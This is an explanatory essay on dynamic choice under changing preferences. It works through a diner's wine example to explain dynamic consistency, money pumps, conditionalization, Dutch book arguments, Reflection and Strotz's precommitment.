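# Dynamic choice under changing preferences: which changes of preference keep choices coherent

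## The wine example and what it means for choices to be coherent

Dynamic choice is the branch of decision theory that deals with decisions spread over time. A series of decisions is harder than a single one because the person may rank the options differently when they make the later decisions. For example, someone might sign up for a marathon in January and hate running by March. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when each choice in a series seems well suited to their concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

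Many changes of preference are harmless. People revise what they want when they learn something relevant, and it would be foolish not to. Other changes lead people to pay for nothing or to abandon their own plans. Decision theorists disagree about which changes keep choices coherent, partly because they mean different things by "coherent". The dispute concerns people who keep at least some of their concerns through the change. Someone who kept none might have no way to make their choices fit together, as the Encyclopedia entry concedes. The example of a diner choosing between two wines shows most of the disagreement.

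### The diner's choice

The diner has to order a glass of red or a glass of white without knowing what the kitchen will serve. There is a 0.7 chance of meat and a 0.3 chance of fish. A utility is a number that stands for how much a person wants an outcome, and the outcomes here are pairings of a wine with a dish:

| | Meat (chance 0.7) | Fish (chance 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 2 |
| White | 4 | 8 |

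The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For red this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. For white it gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. A diner who goes by expected utility therefore orders red. In this example the right wine beats the wrong one by 6 whichever dish arrives, so red has the higher expected utility whenever meat is more likely than fish, and white does whenever fish is more likely.

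The best wine to bring is not always the one that suits the likelier dish, though. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Ellery Eells gives a similar case, adapted from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A dinner guest travelling by bicycle can carry only one bottle and has forgotten whether the hosts plan chicken or beef. Chicken is likelier, with probability 0.6, and white goes best with chicken. Red still has the higher expected utility, 4 against 2, because the guest rates white with beef at −10 but red with chicken at 0.

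Eells then changed the example only by supposing that the hosts might adapt the menu to the bottle. Bringing white now makes chicken 90% likely and bringing red makes beef 70% likely, so white is the better choice, by 8 to 7. The restaurant diner has no such influence, because the chance of meat is 0.7 whatever the diner orders.

This arithmetic doesn't test whether the diner is right to like red wine with meat. Eells describes the theory as being about how a person's beliefs, values and actions must fit together, and remarks that it applies to a monster's deliberation as much as to a saint's. Coherence over time similarly requires only that what a person wants and does at one time fit with what they want and do at another, so a person can be coherent even if their taste in wine is terrible.

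Now suppose the waiter announces fish before the diner orders. Red is then worth 2 and white is worth 8, so the diner switches to white. The four values in the table are unchanged, and only the probability of meat has changed, from 0.7 to 0. In this learning case, the switch looks faultless because the diner wants the same pairings as before and has only learned more about which are available.

### Two reversals that are harder to defend

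A different diner prefers red now but expects to prefer white whether the waiter announces meat or fish, and the waiter is certain to announce one of them. We can call this the either-way reversal. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, define the general case as an "anticipated preference reversal", in which a person prefers option X to option Y but would like Y at least as much as X whether they learned that a certain proposition was true or that it was false.

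Such a diner cannot have the utilities in the table above. Red's lead over white is 6 after news of meat and −6 after news of fish. Its lead before any news is the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−6) = 2.4, which is the gap between 7.6 and 5.2. An average of two negative numbers is always negative, so if white would be ahead after either announcement, it must be ahead already, at least for someone who goes by expected utility, keeps the same utilities throughout and cannot affect the dish.

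People who break one of those conditions, some for recognisable reasons, can end up with the either-way reversal. Elga and Gustafsson argue that, given some fairly weak background assumptions, it affects anyone who is averse to ambiguity, that is, who prefers betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones.

The same pattern can also arise when a choice is evidence about the world. Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* describes a smoker who accepts a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher once urged people to take seriously: a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer, and smoking itself does no damage. While unsure about the gene, the smoker ranks quitting above continuing by 1.8 units, because quitting would be a good sign. Once sure of having the bad version, the smoker would rank continuing higher by 4.2, and once sure of having the good version, by 4.96. The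 pattern depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about one's genes. The diner's order is not evidence about what the kitchen has in the oven, so this explanation doesn't apply to the diner.

In the taste-shift case, the diner knows from the start that the kitchen will serve fish and learns nothing new. Only the diner's liking for each wine with the fish changes. Decision theorists often refer to a person at different times as different "selves", as a convenient manner of speaking. With the fish, the earlier self values red at 8 and white at 6, while the later self, sitting at the table, values red at 6 and white at 8. (These figures replace the fish column of the table, which described someone who never much cared for red with fish.) The earlier self foresees the shift and can irrevocably order red in advance for a fee of 0.5, which leaves red worth 7.5 to the earlier self, still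 more than the 6 for white.

That fee is measured on the earlier self's scale, which may not match the later self's. Eells notes that on the classic theories of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a person's preferences fix their utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point, as with temperature. Doubling all the diner's utilities, or adding 5 to each, would leave every choice unchanged. The two rankings show only that the earlier self prefers red and the later self prefers white, so they give no reason to think that an 8 stands for the same amount of anything for both selves.

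Outside restaurants, too, people often reverse their preferences without learning anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes psychological experiments suggesting that people, like other animals, give extra weight to rewards close at hand, so that they can come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one draws near. Its example is a worker who sincerely plans to save for retirement but prefers one more trivial indulgence each time a contribution falls due, though she has learned nothing new about pensions. A workplace scheme that automatically deposits part of her pay and penalises withdrawals helps her keep to her plan, roughly as the advance order helps the diner. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast, so that the ship would stay on course even if the Sirens' song changed what he wanted.

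### Trees and plans

A decision tree is a diagram that shows the order in which a person makes choices and learns things, and the outcomes that can result. By convention, a square marks a point where the person chooses, and a circle marks a point where the person learns something without choosing. Elga and Gustafsson point out that the probabilities of what the person might learn at a circle don't have to be known.

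Suppose the diner in the learning case may either order at once or wait for the announcement. The tree then looks like this:

- **Square:** order red, order white, or wait.
  - Order red, then a **circle**: meat gives 10, fish gives 2.
  - Order white, then a **circle**: meat gives 4, fish gives 8.
  - Wait, then a **circle**:
    - Meat, then a **square**: red gives 10, white gives 4.
    - Fish, then a **square**: red gives 2, white gives 8.

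A plan specifies what to choose at every point one might reach. "Order red" is a complete plan for a diner who orders at once. A diner who waits needs an instruction for each announcement, which makes four possible plans. "Red if meat, white if fish" has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. "Red regardless" has 7.6 and "white regardless" has 5.2, the same as ordering those wines without waiting. "White if meat, red if fish" has 3.4. Waiting for the announcement is worth 9.4 − 7.6 = 1.8 to this diner, who would accept any smaller loss of utility to hear it before ordering.

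Dynamic consistency means that the plan preferred beforehand is still preferred when the time comes to act on it. Because the definition is about plans, a diner can change their mind about which wine they prefer without violating it. In the learning case, the diner prefers red to white at the start and white to red after hearing "fish". But the best plan already called for white after that announcement, so the diner still wants to follow it.

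The tree for the taste-shift case has no circle. At the first square, the diner either pays to order red in advance or leaves the order open, which leads to a second square where the diner chooses red or white. The best plan by the earlier self's ranking is to leave the order open and then choose red, which yields the full 8 with no fee. But at the second square the diner prefers white, so dynamic consistency fails.

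It also fails in the either-way reversal. The diner prefers the plan "red regardless" to "white regardless", so "white regardless" cannot be the favourite among the four plans. Every other plan calls for red after at least one of the announcements, and if that announcement comes, the diner will want white.

What people do about a failure of dynamic consistency is a separate matter from whether they suffer one. The literature has three standard answers:

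- *Naive choice* means following the plan that looks best now without asking whether one will keep to it. A naive diner in the taste-shift case leaves the order open, expecting free red, and ends up drinking white.
- *Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's later choices and choosing now in the light of them, which in the taste-shift case leads the diner to pay the fee.
- *Resolute choice* means carrying out a plan adopted earlier although one would now choose otherwise if starting afresh. The resolute diner leaves the order open and then asks for red anyway.

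Elga and Gustafsson cite papers by the economists Robert Pollak (1968) and Peter Hammond (1976) on naive and sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen on resolute choice, which he wrote about in the 1980s and 1990s. They also distinguish the naive chooser from the myopic one, who treats each offer as if it were the last and so has no plan to abandon later.

### What "coherent" can mean

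Coherence can mean keeping to one's plans. This is a standard for behavior, whereas dynamic consistency is a standard for preferences, and a person can meet either without the other. The resolute diner keeps the plan to drink red despite no longer preferring it. A weak-willed diner might still prefer the planned wine but order the other one.

Keeping to a plan is not much of an achievement in itself. Someone who resolved to drink white wine with meat and red with fish, and did so, would be keeping to a plan worth 3.4 when one worth 9.4 was available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that there is rational pressure to stick to a plan so long as there is no problem with it. This leaves open whether a change of taste counts as a problem with the plan, and the taste-shift case depends on the answer.

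Coherence can also mean choosing as if from one stable ranking, so that a single fixed ordering of outcomes could explain everything a person chooses at different times. The learning case passes this test because the ranking in the table explains both the original order of red and the later switch. The naive diner in the taste-shift case fails because no single ranking of red with fish and white with fish explains planning for one and then ordering the other. A resolute diner who asks for red at dinner passes, since someone whose taste had never shifted would behave the same way, even though the resolute diner has two rankings and is overruling the later one.

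Decision theorists usually want more from a ranking than an order of first, second and third, because people also have to rank risky prospects. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists four conditions that together imply that a person ranks prospects by expected utility, at least when each prospect has finitely many possible outcomes:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
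- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: a preference between two prospects survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- *Continuity*: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

A person can violate these conditions even if their preferences never change. The Encyclopedia entry describes a man called Alex who steadily prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, so his preferences are stable but do not form a ranking. Alex owns a C and a hundred dollars. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he started with and 97 dollars.

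Coherence can also mean never ending up with something worse than what one could have had for free, as Alex's trades illustrate. A money pump is a series of offers that leads a person to give up, for no gain, something they could have kept. Many philosophers treat vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of irrationality. The idea is appealing because it needs no theory of what people ought to want, since Alex is three dollars worse off by his own standards.

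The standard reply is that someone with foresight would see where the trades lead and refuse the first one. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), by Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, describes this reply as the common view and notes that it had been challenged two decades earlier. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), however, Rabinowicz questioned whether being exploitable proves a person irrational.

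When preferences change, it is also harder to say which outcome is worse, because the answer depends on which ranking is used. The naive diner in the taste-shift case ends up with white wine and no fee. This is a loss by the earlier ranking, 6 where 8 was possible, but the best result on the menu by the later one. Anyone who calls the diner incoherent because of this loss is assuming that the earlier ranking is the one that counts.

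Small penalties avoid the problem. Elga and Gustafsson build their money pump with "sourings" of options. A souring is just like the original option except that it is certainly worse in some respect the person cares about. Red with a fee, for example, is a souring of red without one. If the later self also dislikes the fee, both selves agree that red with the fee is worse, so we can rank the two options without choosing between the selves' tastes in wine.

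By that measure, the sophisticated diner seems to have made a mistake by paying the 0.5, because the tree includes a way to get red for free: leave the order open, then ask for red. But a diner who leaves the order open will not actually ask for red. The fee bought nothing if every branch of the tree counts as available, but if only the branches the diner would actually follow count, it bought red instead of white, at a price the earlier self was glad to pay.

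## The view that only beliefs should change

In the taste-shift case, the diner's earlier and later selves agree about the facts but disagree about which wine is better with the fish. Bayesian decision theorists think a person's earlier and later selves should instead share one ranking of outcomes and differ only in what they know.

The ranking that stays fixed covers full outcomes, meaning a wine together with a dish. A preference for red over white depends on both that ranking and a belief about what the kitchen is cooking, so it can reverse while the ranking stays the same. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) lists the axioms of one standard version of the theory, including that new information should not affect preferences between "pure" consequences. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes the economist Gary Becker's stronger hypothesis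 that people maximize expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and that this provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. The Bayesian view allows each person to have their own ranking, as long as they keep it.

There is a good reason to keep the ranking when one learns something. "Red with fish" already includes the fact about the dish, so the diner can't learn how good that pairing is from the news that the kitchen is serving fish. The news only makes the pairing more likely. But the diner might learn that the fish is tuna, which goes well with red, and then value red with fish at more than 2. A Bayesian would reply that "red with fish" was not a full outcome, because the 2 was an average over tuna, sole and other fish, and the news changed their probabilities. This reply is convenient but a little suspicious, since a Bayesian could try to explain any change of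 mind as the discovery of a missing detail.

### How news changes the choice

Conditionalization means that on learning a fact, a person adopts the probabilities they previously had conditional on that fact. For a fact E with a probability above zero, the new probability of any claim A is

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

When a reliable waiter announces fish, the probability of fish goes from 0.3 to 1 and there is nothing more to calculate. A fallible waiter makes a better illustration. Suppose the waiter names the right dish 90% of the time, whichever dish it is. Out of 100 evenings like this one, the diner should expect the following:

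| | Waiter says "meat" | Waiter says "fish" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen serves meat | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Kitchen serves fish | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

On hearing "fish", the diner discards the 66 evenings on which the waiter says "meat" and keeps the other 34. The kitchen serves fish on 27 of those, so the probability of fish is 27/34, or about 0.79. This is lower than the waiter's accuracy of 0.9 because the kitchen serves meat more often, which gives the waiter more chances to announce fish wrongly. White now has an expected utility of 7.18 and red 3.65, so the diner switches from red to white. On hearing "meat", the diner puts the probability of fish at 3/66, and red has an expected utility of 9.64 against 4.18 for white. The diner uses the same four utilities throughout.

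### The condition for dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency requires the later preference to match the plan. To state this exactly, let f and g be two options, E something the person might learn, and h any third option. The condition is:

*The person prefers f to g after learning E exactly when, beforehand, they prefer "f if E, otherwise h" to "g if E, otherwise h".*

The comparison made beforehand is a conditional preference, a ranking that the person has now on the supposition that E holds. Sosa and colleagues define it by comparing two plans that differ only if E is true. The condition adds that when the person learns E, they rank the options as they had ranked them on the supposition. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) uses a version in which h is g, so the question is whether replacing g with f where E holds would improve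 on g.

In the learning case with a reliable waiter, let E be the announcement of fish, f white wine and g red wine. If h is red, the diner compares "red if meat, white if fish", worth 9.4, with "red regardless", worth 7.6. If h is white, the diner compares "white regardless", worth 5.2, with "white if meat, red if fish", worth 3.4. In both cases, the plan with white after the fish announcement is worth 1.8 more, and the diner also wants white when the announcement comes.

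It's no accident that the margin is the same. The expected utility of "f if E, otherwise h" is the sum of two parts:

P(E) × EU(f given E) + P(not E) × EU(h given not E).

Here EU(f given E) is the average utility of f, weighted by the probabilities conditional on E. The plan "g if E, otherwise h" has the same second part, so subtracting one plan from the other leaves

P(E) × [EU(f given E) − EU(g given E)].

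If P(E) is above zero, this is positive exactly when the bracketed term is positive. A person who conditionalizes and keeps the same utilities calculates that same term after learning E. So their earlier and later rankings must agree, which proves that expected utility with conditionalization satisfies the condition. In the example, the bracketed term is 8 − 2 = 6, and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

The proof also shows how its conclusion can fail. The later bracket contains different utilities if the diner's tastes change, and different weights if the diner does not conditionalize. For people who reject expected utility, the value of a plan may not split into one part for E and another for not-E, so h may affect the comparison between f and g.

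The condition gives no guidance after an event that the person had assigned zero probability. If the waiter announces that there are only omelettes, and the diner had assigned this zero probability, then plans that differ only in that event were equally good beforehand. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this lack of guidance a major drawback of the standard model.

### Why an either-way reversal is impossible

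The same arithmetic applies to the plan of ordering one wine regardless. The expected utility of red is P(E) times its expected utility given E, plus P(not E) times its expected utility given not-E, and likewise for white. Subtracting white from red gives the averaging property:

gap now = P(E) × (gap after learning E) + P(not E) × (gap after learning not-E).

With the reliable waiter, the later gaps of 6 and −6 average to today's 2.4, as before. With the waiter who is right 90% of the time, the gap is 5.45 after "meat" and −3.53 after "fish", and the average, 0.66 × 5.45 + 0.34 × (−3.53), is again 2.4. A more accurate waiter makes the later gaps differ more, but their average stays the same.

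This rules out the either-way reversal, because a diner who prefers red now must expect to still prefer red after at least one possible announcement. Leonard Savage made a similar idea central to his theory and called it the sure-thing principle. It holds that if a person would not prefer f to g after learning that an event had happened, and would not after learning that it had not, then they do not prefer f to g now (quoted in Noor and Yang, 2026, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*).

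The averaging property holds only when both options have the same weights, so it did not constrain Jeffrey's smoker, who thought quitting made the good gene more probable.

Probabilities themselves have an averaging property. Today's 0.7 for meat is the weighted average of the diner's possible later probabilities, 0.66 × 63/66 + 0.34 × 7/34. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this into a general principle called Reflection, which Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes as the requirement that one's current degree of belief in a claim should equal one's expected future degree of belief in it. This is too strong as a rule for everyone. A diner may foresee being quite sure, after a fourth glass, of being fit to drive home, but that is no reason to be sure of it now. The averaging property holds for people who expect to conditionalize, and the fourth glass isn't evidence of fitness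 to drive. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, suggested that Reflection is not a requirement of rationality, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually implement a change in one's probabilities that violates it. The diner can meet that standard by handing over the car keys before starting to drink.

### Why free information never hurts

Waiting for the reliable waiter's announcement is worth 1.8 to the diner. For a Bayesian, the expected value of free information can be zero but never negative, because someone who waits can ignore what they hear and order the wine they would have ordered anyway. Ordering red after every announcement is worth 7.6, so the best plan for a diner who waits must be worth at least that. Dynamic consistency then ensures that the diner will follow the best plan after hearing the announcement.

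How much the information is worth depends on how far it can be trusted to improve the order:

| How often the waiter is right | Best plan | Its value | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Follow the waiter | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | Follow the waiter | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | Follow the waiter or order red regardless | 7.6 | 0 |
| 60% | Order red regardless | 7.6 | 0 |

If the waiter is right 70% of the time, the two dishes are equally likely after he says "fish", and the two wines are equally good. If he is right 60% of the time, red is still better after "fish", so a Bayesian diner orders red whatever he says and loses nothing by listening.

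A diner who updates badly can do worse by listening to the waiter. Suppose the waiter is right 60% of the time but the diner always treats the waiter's word as certain. This diner will order white whenever the waiter says "fish", and that plan is worth only 7.0 by the original probabilities. A diner who knew this about themselves should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 to order before the waiter could speak.

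The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. Getting the information must have no drawback for the diner, such as a fee or the kitchen running out of red during the wait. Hearing the news must not spoil a pleasant surprise or change the diner's tastes, and the dish must not depend on whether the diner asks. Others must be unable to exploit the diner's knowledge, for instance by raising the price of white once the diner has heard "fish". The diner must also rank plans by expected utility. Galanis (2021) found that, for a much wider class of preferences over monetary gambles, a positive value of information is equivalent to one direction of dynamic consistency in decisions that involve only one person.

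### Arguments that updating must take this form

As we have seen, conditionalization is enough to keep an expected-utility maximizer consistent. Its defenders also want to show that no other updating rule would. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, and they mean that each implies the other. Ghirardato (2002) proved this formally in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*.

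A common mistake shows why it holds. The waiter is right 90% of the time, so on hearing "fish" a careless diner concludes that fish is 90% likely, when the correct figure is 27/34. Suppose this diner is offered a choice of two prizes, both of which pay nothing if the waiter says "meat". If the waiter says "fish", the first pays 100 units of utility provided that the kitchen really is serving fish, and the second pays 85 units whatever the dish. Before the waiter speaks, the first prize is worth 0.27 × 100 = 27 and the second 0.34 × 85 = 28.9, so the diner plans to take the second. After hearing "fish", the diner values the first prize at 90 and the second at 85, and so no longer wants to follow the plan. Any departure from conditionalization allows a reversal of this kind, because the sure payment can be set between the value that the person's earlier conditional probability gives the risky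 prize and the value that their new probability gives it.

Other people react too little. Suppose another diner hears "fish" and moves only a third of the way from 0.3 towards 27/34. This diner puts the probability of fish at 0.46 and orders red, having planned to order white. *Conservative Updating* (2021) presents a theory in which such people can violate dynamic consistency only when they can't be completely sure they are making the right decision.

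But an observer should be slow to accuse this second diner of inconsistency. Noor and Yang show how Bayesian updating can look like a mistake when a person doesn't fully trust what they have been told about the source of their information. The person in their model updates as if the information came from a mixture of two sources, one as described and one as the person suspects it might be, weighted by how much they trust the description. Suppose the restaurant advertises that its waiters are right 90% of the time, but the diner thinks there is a 60% chance that this waiter is tossing a coin. The diner should then put the probability of fish at about 0.45 after hearing "fish" and stay with red, and a diner who had thought this through would have planned to do so. Such distrust seems to be common. Noor and Yang report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they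 were not completely confident about how their information had been produced.

**Lewis's betting argument.** David Lewis argued that people who depart from conditionalization can be made to lose money through bets. Teller (1973) published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* and credited it entirely to Lewis. Gallow sets out the bets in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, and we can apply them to the careless diner. Like Gallow, we assume that the diner values money in proportion to its amount and will take any bet whose odds they consider fair.

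1. Before the waiter speaks, a bookmaker offers a bet against fish that is off if the waiter says "meat". If the waiter says "fish", the diner wins $79.41 if the dish is meat and loses $20.59 if it is fish. At odds of 27 to 7, the diner thinks this is fair.
2. If the waiter says "fish", the bookmaker offers a second bet, this time on fish. The diner wins $10 if the dish is fish and loses $90 if it is meat. Having become 90% confident of fish, the diner thinks that this is fair too.

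The diner loses $10.59 after hearing "fish", whichever dish arrives, and breaks even after hearing "meat". The bookmaker can make the loss the same in both cases by adding a third bet at the start, which pays the diner $6.99 if the waiter says "fish" and costs the diner $3.60 if the waiter says "meat". The diner has a 34% chance of winning this bet, so it is also fair. With all three bets, the diner loses $3.60 whatever the waiter says and whatever the kitchen serves. For a diner who reacts too little, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.

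The bookmaker knows nothing about the kitchen that the diner doesn't. This matters because even a rational person can make a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. In Gallow's example, someone pays 60 cents for a dollar bet on a claim, receives evidence against it, and then pays 60 cents for a dollar bet on its opposite. They have paid $1.20 to get $1 back. But no one could have planned this in advance, because the evidence might have supported the claim. Lewis's bookmaker can plan a sure loss knowing only how the diner will respond to each announcement. Gallow credits Brian Skyrms with proving the converse in 1987: when exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive facts will be revealed, no bookmaker can plan a sure loss for someone who conditionalizes.

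The argument applies only to people with a policy for revising their probabilities. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* concedes that the trap requires a rule specified in advance, so someone who picks new probabilities after the event, by whatever method, is not vulnerable. This gap is real, but it doesn't help a diner much, because anyone who wants to make a plan has to predict how they will respond to news, and a person without a policy can't.

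A diner might also foresee the second bet and refuse the first. Maher raised this objection by treating the bets as a single sequence of decisions. Skyrms (1993) took it up and concluded that the argument for conditioning still works under this stricter standard.

A more awkward problem is that a similar betting argument would also prove Reflection, which the diner with the fourth glass rightly violates. Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate the betting arguments that reveal real incoherence, including Lewis's, from those that do not. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test, arguing that it sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If there is no good way to separate the two kinds of argument, a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than Lewis's argument requires.

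Hild (1998), in *The Coherence Argument Against Conditionalization*, replaced the bookmaker with the Diachronic Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you know you will prefer one option later, whatever you learn, you should not prefer the other now. The careless diner breaks this principle with the two prizes. They start out preferring the 85, but they will prefer the chance of 100 after "fish" and be indifferent after "meat", when both prizes pay nothing. This fits Elga and Gustafsson's definition of an anticipated preference reversal, which allows for ties.

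Hild's principle has a technical advantage over betting arguments because it compares whole options. Betting arguments add up the results of several bets, so they assume that a package is worth the sum of its parts. But someone who fears large losses might reasonably accept each bet alone and refuse the whole package. Hild's principle does require the diner to accept that a certain future preference has authority over a present one. That is plausible if the later self knows more, but much less so if the later self will be drunk or have different tastes.

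In a 1976 paper on change of preference, Teller developed another argument that requires neither bets nor predictions. It constrains how preferences may change when a person has learned only E. Suppose two claims, A and B, can each be true only if E is true. If the person was indifferent between winning a prize if A is true and winning the same prize if B is true, then learning E gives them no reason to start favouring one over the other, because A and B both guarantee E.

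This is enough to produce conditionalization. The 100 evenings in the table are like 100 tickets, one of which describes tonight, and the diner thinks each is equally likely to be that one. Hearing "fish" eliminates 66 tickets and doesn't favour any of the other 34. If the remaining tickets stay equally likely, each now has a probability of 1/34, so the 27 with fish have a total probability of 27/34. For other probabilities, the person needs possibilities divided finely enough to make the comparison, such as the results of spinning a roulette wheel in another room.

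Teller's argument seems to me the most persuasive of the three, because it explains what is wrong with the careless diner's 90% and not just what the diner might lose by it. But it relies heavily on the condition that E is *all* the person has learned.

### When evidence does not come as one of a list of facts

Lewis's argument assumes that the diner will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts, such as "the waiter says meat" and "the waiter says fish." Gallow points out that if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can exploit people who conditionalize on them.

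In a variant of the restaurant example, the 0.7 chance of meat divides equally between beef, lamb and pork. The kitchen serves only one dish, and the waiter promises to name two meats that are not on tonight. If the dish is fish, he picks two of the three at random. The diner hears "no beef or lamb", which leaves pork or fish. Conditionalizing on "pork or fish" raises the probability of fish from 0.3 to 0.3/0.533, or 0.56, and white moves ahead of red by 0.75. Any other pair would have had the same effect, so the diner, who now prefers red by 2.4, can foresee preferring white by 0.75 whatever the waiter says. Conditionalization itself produces this either-way reversal.

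The mistake is to ignore how the diner got the information. If the dish were pork, the waiter would have had to say "no beef or lamb". If it were fish, the waiter would have said this only a third of the time. The probability that the dish is fish and the waiter says these words is therefore 0.1, against 0.233 for pork, so the diner should put the probability of fish at 0.1/0.333, which is 0.3 again. The waiter has told the diner nothing useful, and red is still ahead by 2.4. The waiter's possible statements are mutually exclusive, even though the facts they report overlap.

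Hild similarly argued that the coherence argument defeats conditionalization as a "naive, universal" rule, because using it that way is incompatible with Reflection. Gallow thinks there is a deeper problem. If rationality requires avoiding sure losses, then the right response to a piece of evidence depends partly on what else one might have learned, which many defenders of conditionalization deny. In the restaurant, this dependence seems right, and the diner can account for it by treating the waiter's choice of words as part of the evidence. People who have never considered what they might learn can't do this, and Gallow notes that Lewis's argument doesn't apply to them.

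Sometimes no sentence describes the evidence. In Jeffrey's example, a listener hears a voice that might belong to the actors John Gielgud or Laurence Olivier, and within a moment goes from 50% to about 90% confident that it's Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but the listener couldn't describe them, or even recognize a correct description. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. When experience directly changes the probabilities of a set of exclusive possibilities, the person leaves unchanged the probability of everything else conditional on each possibility.

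Suppose a smell from the kitchen might leave the diner either 60% or 20% confident of fish, though the diner couldn't state the evidence for either. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extended work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell and found that we can represent changes like this as ordinary conditionalization in a larger model with extra possibilities if and only if the earlier and later probabilities satisfy a general form of Reflection. In this example, they do if the diner gives a 25% chance to ending up at 0.6 and a 75% chance to ending up at 0.2, since these average to the diner's current 0.3. The rest of the calculation then works as before. Red trails by 1.2 after the stronger smell and leads by 3.6 after the weaker one, which averages to a lead of 2.4, and the chance to sniff before ordering is worth 0.3. If the only possible results were 0.6 and 0.4, no weights could bring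 the average down to 0.3, and no larger model could represent the change as learning. So it is enough that the possible changes in confidence balance, even if the diner can't list the facts that the smell might reveal.

### Changes that no news can explain

This requirement of balance also limits how much a Bayesian can explain away by finding missing details. Suppose a diner values red wine with fish at 8, takes a sip, and lowers the value to 6. Perhaps the diner was unsure how the wine would taste and the sip was disappointing. The change is then learning, which fits the view well as long as the diner had also thought the sip might be a pleasant surprise.

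This explanation doesn't fit the diner in the taste-shift case, who now prefers red to white by 2 and is certain to prefer white to red by 2 at the table. If the shift came from learning, today's gap would have to equal the average of the possible later gaps. Only one later gap is possible, so the diner would already prefer white by 2. Someone who cares only about enjoying the meal, and trusts their later self to know what is enjoyable, should already prefer white. But someone who foresees the shift and still prefers red now ranks full outcomes differently from how they will rank them later. A Bayesian can call one of the rankings a mistake, or look for a rule for how tastes should change. Conditionalization can't help this diner decide whether to pay the 0.5, because the diner has nothing left to learn.

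## The view that a chooser should forecast changed tastes and plan around them

A diner who has nothing left to learn about the evening can still predict that she will come to like white wine. Economists have mostly treated this later liking as one more fact about the future, like the price of the wine, and asked what the earlier self should do given that fact. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time.

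The approach goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if their expectations about their future desires and means prove correct. In general, they won't. Someone who foresees this faces a constraint beyond their budget, because they won't carry out some of the plans they can afford.

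### Working backwards from the table

Economists call the sophisticated diner's method backward induction. It starts with the last choice in the tree and moves towards the first:

1. At the table, the later self values red at 6 and white at 8, and so will order white.
2. The earlier self therefore crosses out the plan "leave the order open, then ask for red". Two possibilities remain: white, which the earlier self values at 6, and red ordered in advance, worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5.
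3. Since 7.5 is more than 6, the earlier self pays the fee.

The naive diner skips step 1, thinks leaving the order open is worth 8, and gets 6. Foresight is therefore worth 1.5 to the earlier self, who would pay any fee below 2.

Strotz distinguished two responses to a foreseen change in tastes. In *precommitment*, a person removes a future option or attaches a penalty to it, as the diner does by ordering ahead. In *consistent planning*, a person who can't bind themselves looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Both follow from the same backward reasoning. Strotz thought precommitment was common and explained why people joined Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return. He took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have used.

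The method depends heavily on predicting the later choice. Suppose the later self will value both wines at 7. Leaving the order open is then worth 8 to the earlier self if the later self picks red and 6 if it picks white, so a tiny change in the later taste can change that value by 2. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2005) shows that, because of such jumps, Strotz's model may not be well defined when a person has infinitely many options.

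Few people seem to reason this way in the laboratory. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, had 50 students at the University of York make choices in twelve decision trees and bid for the right to play them. The trees involved gambles for money, with no change of taste, but they posed a similar problem for people who don't go by expected utility, because the plan they preferred at the first choice could require a move they would not want to make at the second. Most of the students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. This weakens economic models that assume everyone already looks ahead, though it doesn't make looking ahead bad advice. Hey and Lotito observe that much of the work on impatient consumers assumes that everyone looks ahead.

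### Impatience that changes with the date

Strotz's main example was a consumer spreading a fixed stock of something over time. The weight this consumer gives to a future pleasure might depend on its calendar date or on how far away it is. Strotz might care more about champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, or because the day is nearly here. Weighting by calendar date causes no inconsistency, because a birthday is equally special from any distance.

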